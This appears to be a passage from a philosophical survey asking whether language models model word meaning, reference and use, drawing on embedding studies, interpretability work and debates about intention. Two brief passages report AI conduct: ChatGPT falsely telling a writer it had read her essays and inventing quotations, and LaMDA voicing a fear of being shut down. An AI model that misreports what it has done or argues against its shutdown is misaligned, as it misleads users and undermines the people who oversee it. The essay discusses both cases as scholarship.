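Together, the two studies make it very hard to maintain that RoBERTa's static embeddings are placeholders or record only grammar. That refutes eliminativism for this model, but RoBERTa dates from 2019, has 12 layers, and learned by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. A larger network could get more of a word's meaning from context. The result also covers only what the embeddings contain, and the later layers could leave the information about pleasantness unused.

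### Politicians and opposites

One of the 67 clusters centres on Trump, Obama, Putin, Tillerson and Clinton. We can learn something from it about the news in the years before 2019, but hardly anything about the meaning of "Tillerson". On one influential view, the meaning of a name is just the person it refers to, and someone can use "Tillerson" correctly without knowing that he was a politician. Grindrod and Grindrod accept that such models do not clearly separate knowledge of words from knowledge of the world.

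How serious this is depends on whether truths about meaning can be separated from truths about the world. W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can say without circularity which sentences are true by meaning alone and which are true because of how things are. If he was right, we can't fault the embeddings for failing to make a distinction that we can't make ourselves. But then, as with the lake in Varland, the word meaning answer would make the same predictions as the use answer. To distinguish the two, supporters of the word meaning answer need clear cases of relations that hold whatever happens in the world, such as the relation between "car" and "vehicle" or between "disgusting" and unpleasantness.

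The second objection is that opposites appear in similar contexts. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are equally ordinary sentences, so similarity of context puts "hot" close to "cold". This could be a serious problem for a model of inferential meaning, since "hot" implies "not cold". RoBERTa's clusters separate some opposites but not others. "Smaller" is grouped with "bigger", and "sadness" with "excitement", but "horrible" and "fantastic" are in different clusters.

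The objection is sound against anyone who treats closeness as sameness of meaning, but vectors record more than closeness. Two words can be close together and still differ in a consistent direction. Grindrod recounts that Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the word2vec vector for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and got a result close to "queen". They found that "uncle" and "aunt" differed in much the same way. Larger contexts also help tell such words apart. "Blow on it first, it's still too" fits "hot" better than "cold", but a count that covers only two words on either side, as in Levy and Goldberg's experiments, would leave out "Blow on it".

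There is some direct evidence that LLMs distinguish a word's opposites from words with similar meanings. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examined how attention heads in models of various sizes and designs change a word's vector when they pass it on. Some of these heads turn "hot" into "cold", "true" into "false" and "north" into "south". The post used hand-picked words, so it doesn't show how many opposites such heads cover. But a head that turns "hot" into "cold" rather than "warm" must use information in the vector besides its closeness to other words.

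### Are word meanings made of parts?

Besides comparing whole vectors, researchers want to know what each vector is made of. Examining individual neurons helps little, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across many neurons.

Researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to try to separate these patterns. It is trained to reproduce the activity of one layer of an LLM after passing it through a very wide middle layer, with thousands or even millions of neurons. To prevent the network from simply copying the activity across, training penalizes the total activity in the middle layer, so the network must rebuild each pattern from only a few neurons. Many of these neurons are interpretable. For example, one responds to mentions of salt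 and another to legal citations. Each neuron corresponds to a direction in the LLM's vector space, which researchers call a feature.

In an old dispute about meaning, holists hold that an expression means what it does because of its relations to all or many of the other expressions in the language. Grindrod and two co-authors argued that LLMs embody this view, because they represent each word by how close it is to the others. Researchers commonly say that two models represent a word's meaning in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even when its vectors have nothing in common. Features suggest instead that "king" has its meaning because it combines *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and that "queen" is close to it only because they share some of these parts.

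Grindrod argues that the features don't support this, because the pieces from which something can be rebuilt aren't necessarily its meaningful parts. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could rebuild many words from the same strips, but we would learn nothing about meaning from them.

Grindrod also looks at what the features respond to. In a small one-layer model, four features are noticeably active for "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael describes himself as growing grim about the mouth. The strongest by far responds to forms of "grow". The others respond to words ending in "-ing", first-person contexts, and verbs that go with parts of the body. Together, the four features describe the word's role in the sentence rather well, but nearly all of its meaning is in the feature for the word itself. Grindrod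 chose this example because it was unusually tidy.

The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. If it has one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily", it can reduce total activity by narrowing the first to women's names other than "Lily". With more features, an autoencoder may replace *red* and *square* with *red square*, *blue square* and so on, so that only one feature needs to be active at a time. Researchers have built autoencoders with up to 34 million features, far more than there are words. Newer designs push some features to be more general, but the samples that Grindrod lists still include topics as specific as tissue staining.

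He concludes that holism survives and that features join words as further points in the network of similarities. The first half of his argument, against basic parts, is persuasive, but ruling out a rival doesn't show that holism is true. We can reconstruct a map of cities from the distances between them, yet Madrid would be in the same place if Oslo had never existed. Likewise, embeddings arranged by similarity show that an LLM records relations between words, but not that these relations give words their meanings. And if a word's meaning depends on its nearest neighbours, "king" may depend on "queen" and "throne" but hardly on "soup". The word meaning answer doesn't require holism anyway, because it doesn't depend on how relations of meaning come about.

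### Do the representations affect the output?

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can test this by altering the information and seeing whether the network's output changes. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at a high level. Claude then kept talking about the bridge, and even claimed to be it. Grindrod notes that such experiments push features well beyond their normal range and often make a model produce nonsense. They show that a feature can influence the output, but not that it normally does.

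Circuit tracing comes closer to showing how a model normally operates. The method replaces parts of the network with interpretable features and follows how some of them activate others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Grindrod's description of one result, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates features for capitals and for states, then one for Texas, and together they raise the probability of "Austin". The network needs to combine something about the word "capital" with a fact about Dallas, so it uses both word meaning and knowledge of the world. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished chatbot whose training went beyond predicting text, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the mechanism comes from text prediction.

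If a network represents meanings and not just word forms, translations should share representations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that different languages share a representation in a model's internal layers, and that later layers turn it into a particular language. The researchers could change the output language by changing a small set of features in the final layers. Measurements of such sharing need care, though. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses whether some of the overlap between English and French texts comes from features for position in the text, which would be active whatever the sentences meant.

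Another approach tests the network without altering it, using tasks in which familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to LLMs in plain English, without example sentences. They were challenging a strong reading of the phrase "stochastic parrot", on which LLMs rely only on surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, the base model Llama 3, and Qwen both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each system attempted each task 50 times.

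The first set of tasks tests whether models use strange material merely because it appears in the prompt. In one condition, the prompt contained a list of rare letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed their prompts, both conditions should have produced many rare pairs. For GPT-4o, rare pairs typically made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57 per cent in the second. For Qwen with reasoning, the figures were 2 and 63 per cent. Echoing can't explain this gap, but the prompts also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute all of it to how they presented the list.

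A second set of experiments tests a relation of meaning directly. The models had to add an irrelevant verb after every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". One version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Verbs near each other in ordinary English are usually related, so this instruction goes against the statistics of the corpus. With this instruction, the pairs became less similar in all five models, although the models also marked fewer verbs correctly. The measure was cosine similarity, so "open" followed by "close" would still have correctly counted as a related pair.

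The hardest tasks were translations with an answer key. One had about 15 rules, including a switch between two sets of tense endings. The ending "-qw" marked the past in the first set and the future in the second, so copying it gave the wrong tense. All five systems came closer to the key than random strings did, but a model that copied fragments of the prompt might do so too. Another translation task prevented such copying by requiring symbols that didn't appear in the prompt, mostly digits and punctuation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen occasionally produced the exact answer.

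Familiar word sequences can't easily explain even one exact answer to such a task, and Zimmerman and colleagues found nothing relevant when they searched eight large training corpora for pieces of their prompts and answers. But they observed only the outputs, so they can't identify which representations the models used. Their claim is also weakest for base models, which matter most to the answer that language models model word meaning. Llama, the only base model of the five, used hardly any rare letter pairs in the story task, and its output in the new "language" was not reliably different from what it wrote after merely seeing the list. That may be because a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so its failure to follow them doesn't show that it lacks the relations of meaning needed to do so.

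## Does a language model's output refer to anything or mean anything?

Words are related to each other, as "car" is to "vehicle", and also to things. "Car" applies to cars, and "Canberra" names a city. This relation between words and things is called reference. A corpus contains no examples of it, because it contains the word "coconut" but no coconuts. If reference is part of what words mean, a network trained on text may model only part of their meaning. Some critics think such a network doesn't model meaning at all.

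### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for the stronger claim. It has three premises.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intentions, the things speakers want to get across to hearers. These intentions usually concern something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form, that is, from strings of words.
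3. Nobody can learn the relation in the first premise from form alone.

It follows that training a network to predict text cannot, even in principle, teach it meaning.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) retells a thought experiment that supports the third premise. An octopus eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly, but it has never come across the things they talk about. If it suddenly had to pick out a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help. Nor would knowing which words usually accompany "coconut", since it doesn't know what those words refer to.

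The second premise is true of a base model trained only on text, so the dispute is mainly about the other two. The octopus can't find the coconut, but it may still have learned that coconuts are a kind of food, and the thought experiment gives no reason to deny this. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, adds that statistical analysis can uncover properties that nobody marked in the data. Researchers have read parts of speech and co-reference (which expressions pick out the same thing) from the internal states of BERT, which was trained on text without labels for either. So receiving only form doesn't show that a network learns only about form.

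The third premise is more plausible if we restrict it to reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If the statistics of its texts were the same as ours, a network trained on them would have the same parameters and produce the same output. This is coherent, but the new interpretation would have to preserve every pattern in the text, including those that come from one sentence implying another. If "soup" simply meant what we mean by "road", people would write about cars parked on the soup, and the statistics would change. The case therefore suggests that text alone doesn't determine what words refer to, though inferential meaning would stay much the same.

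### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus argument assumes but does not show that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent. Nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, yet we understand the phrase at once. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once took them for two bodies.

The two researchers' most developed example is the postage stamp. We could recognise stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that existed only as an online record, though nobody considered all these objects when learning the word. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The word gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its place among other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, we knew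 immediately that we could buy stamps with them. On this view, a network that links stamps to letters and delivery in the right way has acquired some of the word's meaning. The octopus has also acquired some meaning, but not the part about what a coconut looks like.

These examples show that a phrase can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole language could have meaning if none of its words referred to anything. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" because we understand "aphid" and "accordion", which both apply to real things. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that a language could have meaning without any reference. They treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, which matters for some words and not for others.

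Piantadosi and Hill also have to explain how text could teach a network conceptual roles. They argue that people's concepts generated the text, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the concepts, just as one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. The transformer trained on simulated orbits failed to work out gravity this way, but working backwards may be possible in principle even if a particular network hasn't done it. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the question is empirical, and they claim only partial success for LLMs.

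Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more basic objection, that a pattern of inference makes a symbol mean "and" only if the symbol joins things that already express something true or false. Suppose an LLM uses "and" exactly as logic requires, moving from two sentences to their conjunction and from the conjunction back to either sentence. An electrical component that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high has the same structure, yet its output does not mean "and".

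This objection has real force against the claim that LLMs mean something by their words, but much less against the claim that they model meaning. The electrical component is a good model of conjunction, and engineers use it as one. A network could likewise model the inferential relations among words even if its own symbols meant nothing.

### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard sorts the positions in this debate with four yes-or-no questions: whether LLMs have inferential meaning, whether their internal structure gives them reference, whether external causes give them reference, and whether only chatbots get reference from such causes. The questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, but he finds defenders for only five and then adds one of his own.

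| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? | What would supply the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No | |
| Inference only | Yes | No | |
| Structural match | Yes | Yes | An internal structure that resembles that of the world |
| Chains of use | Yes | Yes | The history of the words in a community of speakers |
| Feedback | Yes | Chatbots only | Exchanges with people who respond to the system |
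| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and history |

Bender and Koller hold that LLMs learn only form. Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill under "inference only", which fits them roughly, because they leave some room for reference. He suspects the two camps mostly agree. Anyone who denies that LLMs have any inferential meaning would have to say that they memorised all their inferences, and he thinks their limited memory rules this out. If he is right, the remaining disagreement is about reference.

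### Dictionaries without translations

One argument for reference starts from translation. Word vectors can be trained separately on English and German text, with no translations in either. If the words of the two languages stand in similar relations to each other, rotating one set of vectors to fit the other puts "Hund" next to "dog". Early versions of this method needed some known pairs to start, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words. Later versions needed none. They train one network to map vectors from one language to the other, and a second to distinguish the mapped vectors from real ones, until the second can no longer do so.

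Søgaard argues that LLMs must have learned more than grammar and inferential meaning, because people can extract bilingual dictionaries from them in this way and could not do so if LLMs had learned only those two things.

The first step of this argument looks false. The method matches relations among English words with relations among German words, and inferential meaning consists of relations among words. An archaeologist with large archives in two undeciphered scripts might discover, by comparing patterns, that a sign in one script corresponds to a sign in the other, and still have no idea that both mean "dog". Piantadosi and Hill cite alignment between languages as support for conceptual role, which they could hardly do if alignment required reference.

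Søgaard could reply that the patterns match because English and German speakers live in the same world, where dogs bark and people park cars on roads. That is probably why they match, but a common cause isn't enough for reference. Two trees may have matching growth rings because they lived through the same droughts, yet the rings don't refer to the droughts.

Søgaard has better evidence from outside language. Li and colleagues (2023) found that language models could be matched with computer vision models after very little supervision, although the two kinds of network differ in design, data and task. One side of this match comes from pictures of dogs rather than another set of words. Similar work matches LLMs with recordings of brain activity, but Søgaard admits that poor performance measures compromise some of it. He claims evidence only for weak reference, which he defines as a relation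 to some representation of the world, and not for strong reference, a relation to the world itself. This is a weak claim, since even a set of German word vectors can count as a representation of the world.

#### What a map of colours leaves open

Colour is a good test case because we know how colours relate to one another independently of what people write about them. Piantadosi and Hill report that Abdou and colleagues (2021) recovered the main geometry of colour space from a model trained only on text. Roughly, the model had similar representations for words whose colours look alike. Patel and Pavlick (2021) found that LLMs could align such a structure with the real one after a few examples that paired words with colours.

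An idealised case shows what those examples add. Six colours are equally spaced around a circle: red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. Suppose that a text-trained network arranges the six colour words in a circle too, with every distance correct. We can still lay the circle of words over the circle of colours in twelve ways, because we can turn it to any of six positions and also flip it. All twelve preserve every distance, so a measure that compares distances gives each of them a perfect score, including the two that put "red" on cyan. Showing the network which colour is red leaves two ways, and showing it yellow as well leaves one.

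Real colours are less symmetrical than this, so fewer placements would fit, and perhaps only one. Even so, the match alone isn't enough for the network's words to refer to colours, because resemblance runs in both directions and the colours don't refer to the words. Philosophers have also objected that structural matches are too easy to find, ever since M. H. A. Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928. Søgaard answers this objection well by pointing out that the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so nobody can choose the relations afterwards to make the match work.

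Søgaard then appeals to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a structural match can give a system's states content if the match directly explains why the system succeeds. Søgaard thinks LLMs meet this condition. They use distances and directions among vectors to draw inferences, and models whose structure more closely matches that of other languages or knowledge bases do better on tasks.

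Whether this is enough for a model's output to refer to the world depends on what counts as success. A base model succeeds when it predicts text, and the layout of the world helps only to the extent that the text reflects it. A network trained on a long series of fantasy novels could represent the towns of an invented continent in their correct relative positions. This internal map would help it predict the next chapter just as a map of France helps with travel guides, but there is no continent for the map to refer to. The map of France differs because French place names go back to people who had been to France, not because of anything in the map's structure.

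### Names and chains of use

Externalist views of meaning hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. On Saul Kripke's influential account, somebody gives a person a name, others pick it up, and each later use refers to that person because it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to the naming.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to LLMs with an example. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of it, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats the claim to her teacher. The claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, so Lucy has referred to him even though her only belief about him is wrong. If she can do this from a web page, perhaps an LLM can too. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that its training data consist of "forms with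 particular histories of meaningful use". By the same reasoning, a chatbot that calls Lake Orrin the deepest lake in Varland has produced a falsehood about Orrin.

Kripke added a condition that LLMs may not meet. To continue a chain, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, your use no longer refers to the emperor. Steffen Koch, who also uses Kripke's theory to defend reference in LLMs, suggests a more generous reading, on which a speaker must only not intend to use the name differently. An LLM that intends nothing would meet that condition.

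Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that this reading is too generous. If someone talked about Barack Obama and then told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him. Green thinks a speaker needs an intention to refer, though it may be implicit, like the intentions that guide us when we walk or eat. He adds that Koch's strategy covers names and words for kinds of things, but not words like "every", "not" and "might".

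Green's own argument is shorter. It starts from what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. A person who knows no Swahili, but has learned which word is the noun and which the verb, can utter "Mbwa anabweka" and thereby produce a sentence that means that the dog barks, even if she doesn't know what it means. Dust that settled in the same shape would not be a sentence, because grammar played no part in how it settled. LLMs are sensitive to grammar, Green argues, so their output consists of real words with their usual meanings. But sensitivity to grammar can't always settle which meaning a word has, since "bat" is a noun whether it stands for an animal or for a piece of sports equipment.

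#### Consumers of names

Grindrod looks for theories that explain reference without requiring any intention from the speaker. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers of a naming practice. Producers can recognise the person or thing named and so add new information about it. Consumers depend on what producers have passed on, as all of us do when we talk about Aristotle, but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod argues that LLMs are consumers. They have stored much of the information associated with each name, and even before further training, models such as BERT and GPT-2 do fairly well at sorting names into people, places and organisations. LLMs differ from ordinary speakers, who are producers for some names and consumers for others, in being only consumers.

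This is a convincing account of how a text-trained model differs from us. But Evans himself required speakers to show that they intend to take part in the practice, partly to settle which person a name refers to when several people share it. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests, following Eliot Michaelson, that what happens later in a conversation might settle this instead.

The second theory Grindrod uses is Ruth Millikan's, which holds that a linguistic form survives because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. The indicative mood survives because it tends to give hearers true beliefs. A particular use of a form has its meaning because it is copied from earlier uses that were useful in this way, whatever the speaker has in mind. An ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence fails this condition, because the usefulness of the words played no part in producing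 it. Grindrod argues that the usefulness of words does play a part in producing an LLM's output, since the network has learned the factors that led people to use each word when they did. A program that uses only the previous word has picked up too little of this to qualify. Grindrod accepts that LLMs meet the condition in a very different way from people.

Søgaard objects that the externalist argument sets far too low a bar for understanding. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be causally connected to its training text like any other model, and so would count as understanding language. This objection counts against inferring understanding from a model's causal history, but not against the more modest claim that words keep their reference when a machine reproduces them. A photocopy of a book still refers to whatever the book refers to, even though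 photocopying involves no understanding.

Even if an LLM's words refer because of where they came from, that doesn't show that the LLM models their meanings. The copied words refer for the same reason, and nobody would call the copier a model of English. To find out whether an LLM models those meanings, we would still have to look at the network's structure and behaviour.

### Does the producer have to intend anything?

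The question of intentions has come up with every theory of names so far. Two recent papers address it directly and disagree about whether LLMs' output is meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if their producer has the right intentions, that LLMs can't have such intentions, and that their output is therefore meaningless. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. They note that training rewards a chatbot for texts that people prefer, and that nothing guarantees it will consistently favour texts that express a particular proposition. But they conclude that the output is meaningful, because they deny that words need such intentions to have meaning, even when people utter them.

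The case for the premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, so her word must have meant the animal, and it seems to have done so because she intended it to. They find that meaning depends on intention in other cases too. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman might be wearing the glasses, and they might belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a five-year-old of 130 centimetres compared with other five-year-olds, but false compared with people in general. More generally, they argue that any string of marks could have endlessly many meanings, so something must connect a particular use with a particular set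 of conventions, such as the British or the Canadian ones for "boot". They think this is the speaker's intention, which may be implicit and need not involve any thought about conventions.

Stone and Stojnić answer with cases in which people's words don't match their intentions. Someone in a trivia contest wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but she slips and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her sentence still means that rats belong to that family, which is false, so she loses the point. Similarly, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

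In their view, which word a sound is depends on the item in the speaker's mental vocabulary that led to it, and on that item's history. For example, "racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning sports equipment have different origins, and we store them separately. This theory also gives the right result for Sita. Her thought of the animal activated the word for the animal, so we need no further intention to explain why she said something false. Her case therefore doesn't help us choose between the two accounts, but the slips support Stone and Stojnić's.

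However, the contestant was intentionally speaking English and trying to answer a question. Her mistake shows that a word can keep its meaning when the speaker didn't intend to use it, but not that words would have meaning if their producer intended nothing. To support that further claim, Stone and Stojnić rely on an analogy with a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. Grindrod adds Emma Borg's point that people may have needed intentions to set up a convention without needing them each time they follow it. Together these points make it reasonable to say that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when a chatbot outputs it.

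Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still insist that nothing inside an LLM selects one meaning of an ambiguous word. They write that "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment, but this is true only of the static embedding, before later layers take account of the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two uses of "racket", because one tends to occur near "tennis" and "serve" and the other near "din" and "banging". When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the network probably represents the animal sense. This representation isn't an intention, but it can select a word, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say intentions do.

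Pronouns are harder. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse determine what a pronoun refers to. Their best example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to think the writer has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, although "her" could sensibly refer to Thatcher. Because the two clauses are parallel, the object of the second refers back to the object of the first. If readers simply looked for the most plausible intention, they would pick Thatcher.

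But some sentences allow more than one such connection. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Stanley if the clauses are parallel, and Phil if she is reacting to what he did. The rules determine whom "him" refers to once the connection is settled, but something else must settle the connection. When a human writes the sentence, the obvious candidate is what the writer had in mind. When an LLM produces it without any helpful context, there may be no fact about whom Liz poked. Some of the LLM's sentences would then be indeterminate, but it wouldn't follow that all of them are meaningless.

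Those who conclude that a language model's output is meaningless have to explain how people learn from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly argues that the output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. People can learn real facts from such games. For example, someone who is told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. In the same way, Mallory says, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou.

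Stone and Stojnić find this sort of explanation cumbersome. They discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays, then quoted lines she never wrote. One would naturally complain that these statements were false, and meaningless strings can't be false. A fictionalist could answer that they were false within the game. Guinzburg has the same reason to be annoyed on either account, so the example supports Stone and Stojnić mainly because their description is simpler.

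### Can feedback supply reference?

The remaining position is that chatbots can refer to things but base models cannot. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a system can come to share people's concepts if it depends on what they tell it and corrects its concepts when experts disagree. Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified this view. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think a system's states can be about the world only if the system has some function directed at the world. For example, a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because evolution gave it a mechanism for catching flies. Predicting the next token concerns only relations among words. But if people rate replies for truth, and training makes the true ones more likely, the system may acquire a function of matching how things are.

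Mollo and Millière also allow for possibilities other than feedback. A prompt with worked examples might give a model a standard of correctness for the task at hand, and a model might learn the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of play. A base model could have both, so Søgaard's "chatbots only" label doesn't fully fit their view.

Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage of training should determine whether an LLM's output has meaning, when text prediction accounts for most of what impresses us about LLMs. GPT-3 did well on many tasks without being trained on feedback. But a theory of a system's function need not reflect how impressive the system is. A signature, for example, adds very little text to a contract but can make it legally binding.

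In his objection, Søgaard imagines a base model, A, that already answers so well that feedback training changes none of its parameters. The resulting chatbot, B, is identical to A, yet on the view he attacks, B refers to things and A does not. If people then uploaded both and made copies of the copies, some of these identical files would be able to refer and others would not, depending only on which original they came from, which he considers absurd.

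Externalists are familiar with this kind of objection and can accept the result. They can point out that a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. They can also say that feedback must help to explain why the parameters are as they are, so feedback that changed nothing gives B no new function. Søgaard anticipates this second reply and says it implies that changing one parameter in a billion, in the hundredth decimal place, could separate a model that understands from one that doesn't. That would be strange if understanding were all or nothing, but a supporter of the feedback view can say that understanding comes in degrees.

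The objection also fits poorly with Søgaard's own position. He thinks internal structure fixes the reference of some words, such as those for colours, while chains of use fix that of others, such as proper names. This division is sensible, because RoBERTa's embeddings place "Tillerson" among the politicians, but similarity to other politicians can't make the name refer to one man in particular, and a chain of use can. But if a name's reference depends on its history, the same name could refer to different people in two identical models. If two communities produced the same texts word for word, but "Tillerson" was a different man in each, networks trained on the two corpora could have exactly the same parameters, and on Søgaard's view the name would still refer to a different man in each network. He therefore can't object to the feedback view merely because it treats identical models differently.

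A better objection is that feedback could give a model a function directed at the world only if somebody along the way measured something. In the lake example, raters who never check the popular belief connect the chatbot only to their own opinions, which were already common in the corpus. Raters who look up the survey connect the chatbot to the lakes, though only through another text. Feedback from people who rate only what pleases them would therefore not be enough.

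## Do language models model language use?

Kripke and Evans explain what a name refers to by how a community has used it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave use a much larger role in explaining meaning. In section 43 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he writes that for "a large class of cases" in which we use the word "meaning", though not all, we can explain it by saying that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language." He adds that we sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer.

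Durt and colleagues point out that Wittgenstein claims less than "meaning is use", the usual short version of his view. We can usually explain a word by describing what people do with it, and we can sometimes explain a name by pointing to what it names. Wittgenstein calls an activity that includes speech, such as giving orders or telling jokes, a language game. For him, a word's use is the part it plays in such a game, not how often it occurs with other words in a collection of texts. So whether an LLM models use depends on how much of these activities is recorded in the text it is trained on.

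### The contours of use

Durt and colleagues think enough of language use shows up in text for an LLM to model the "statistical contours" of use, and with them part of meaning. Speakers reuse phrases that others have made familiar, and each use makes those phrases a little more familiar. The three researchers compare a language to a glove that hands have shaped and that now guides how hands move in it. An LLM models the shape that use has given the language, without the speakers who use it.

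Researchers asked GPT-3 whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences, a question from a real survey about the Covid pandemic. It produced a believable account of growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. Nobody had the experiences in that answer, but people describe such experiences in familiar ways, and the network had learned those patterns.

The contours are incomplete because the corpus contains only writing and transcripts, and most of the world's languages have no writing. Readers supply missing context themselves, so they don't notice some of the loss. The contours are also distorted because training favours what people write often, including clichés. When someone asked Google's LaMDA what it was afraid of, its reply was that it had a very deep fear of being shut down and had never said so out loud before. Durt and colleagues trace this to stories like *2001: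 A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer pleads with the man who is disconnecting it.

Lupyan (2025) states a stronger claim in his title, *Large language models have learned to use language*. He takes using language to mean doing things with it, such as working out what others think, coordinating with them and persuading them. He dismisses critics who fault LLMs for failing to diagram sentences according to a particular theory of grammar, because his five-year-old can't do that either and is a highly competent speaker. He cites a 2025 study in which LLMs passed the Turing test, and an informal experiment of his own in which GPT-5 was as good as adults at writing grammatical but meaningless sentences, like "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins".

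His evidence is mostly about chatbots. He calls base models lousy conversationalists. In his preliminary tests, they could write implausible sentences ("A cat barks at the dog") but struggled to write meaningless ones. They seemed to gain that ability after further training on a small set of instructions, none of which concerned grammar.

Even if chatbots use language, it doesn't follow that they model its use. An English speaker uses the language, but we couldn't learn from that one person how often English speakers say "no rush". A base model might estimate that frequency well and still be very bad at conversation.

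Many critics accept that LLMs have formal competence, a command of linguistic rules and patterns, but deny them functional competence, which also takes reasoning and a grasp of situations. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, reply that nobody has separated the two in LLMs. Some people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still compose music, so we can test their thinking without words. Tests of an LLM's reasoning are written in text, and it may pass or fail them because of the wording. This is a reason to suspend judgement on functional competence rather than accept either Lupyan's optimism or the critics' denials.

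### What a transcript keeps of a promise

The question is hard to answer partly because "use" can mean how often expressions occur in text, the activities in which people speak, or correct use. An invented example shows how much these differ. Ana has borrowed Tom's drill. At his door she says, "I promise I'll bring it back on Saturday," and he says, "No rush." Someone transcribes the exchange, and the transcript becomes part of a corpus.

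| Sense of "use" | What the transcript keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in text | The words and their order, hence one more case of "I promise" before "I'll" | Nothing about this exchange, but most promises never reach a corpus |
| Activity | That Ana spoke and Tom answered | The drill, their voices, their history, and what happened on Saturday |
| Correct use | Tom's acceptance, and any complaint or excuse that someone later writes down | Whether Ana meant it, and whether Tom's "No rush" released her from the date |

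The transcript doesn't contain the word "drill", so a reader couldn't tell what "it" referred to. Other texts supply some of this missing context. Novels describe the borrowed object, the borrower's guilt and the awkward visit a week late. But a promise kept without trouble makes a dull story, so broken promises are probably more common in fiction than in life.

A base model is trained to match frequencies in text. It models people's activities only as far as they affect what people write, but it can model some of them quite well because people write so much about what they do. Whether it models correct use is the hardest of the three questions and needs a separate argument.

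### Why use and meaning are not simple rivals

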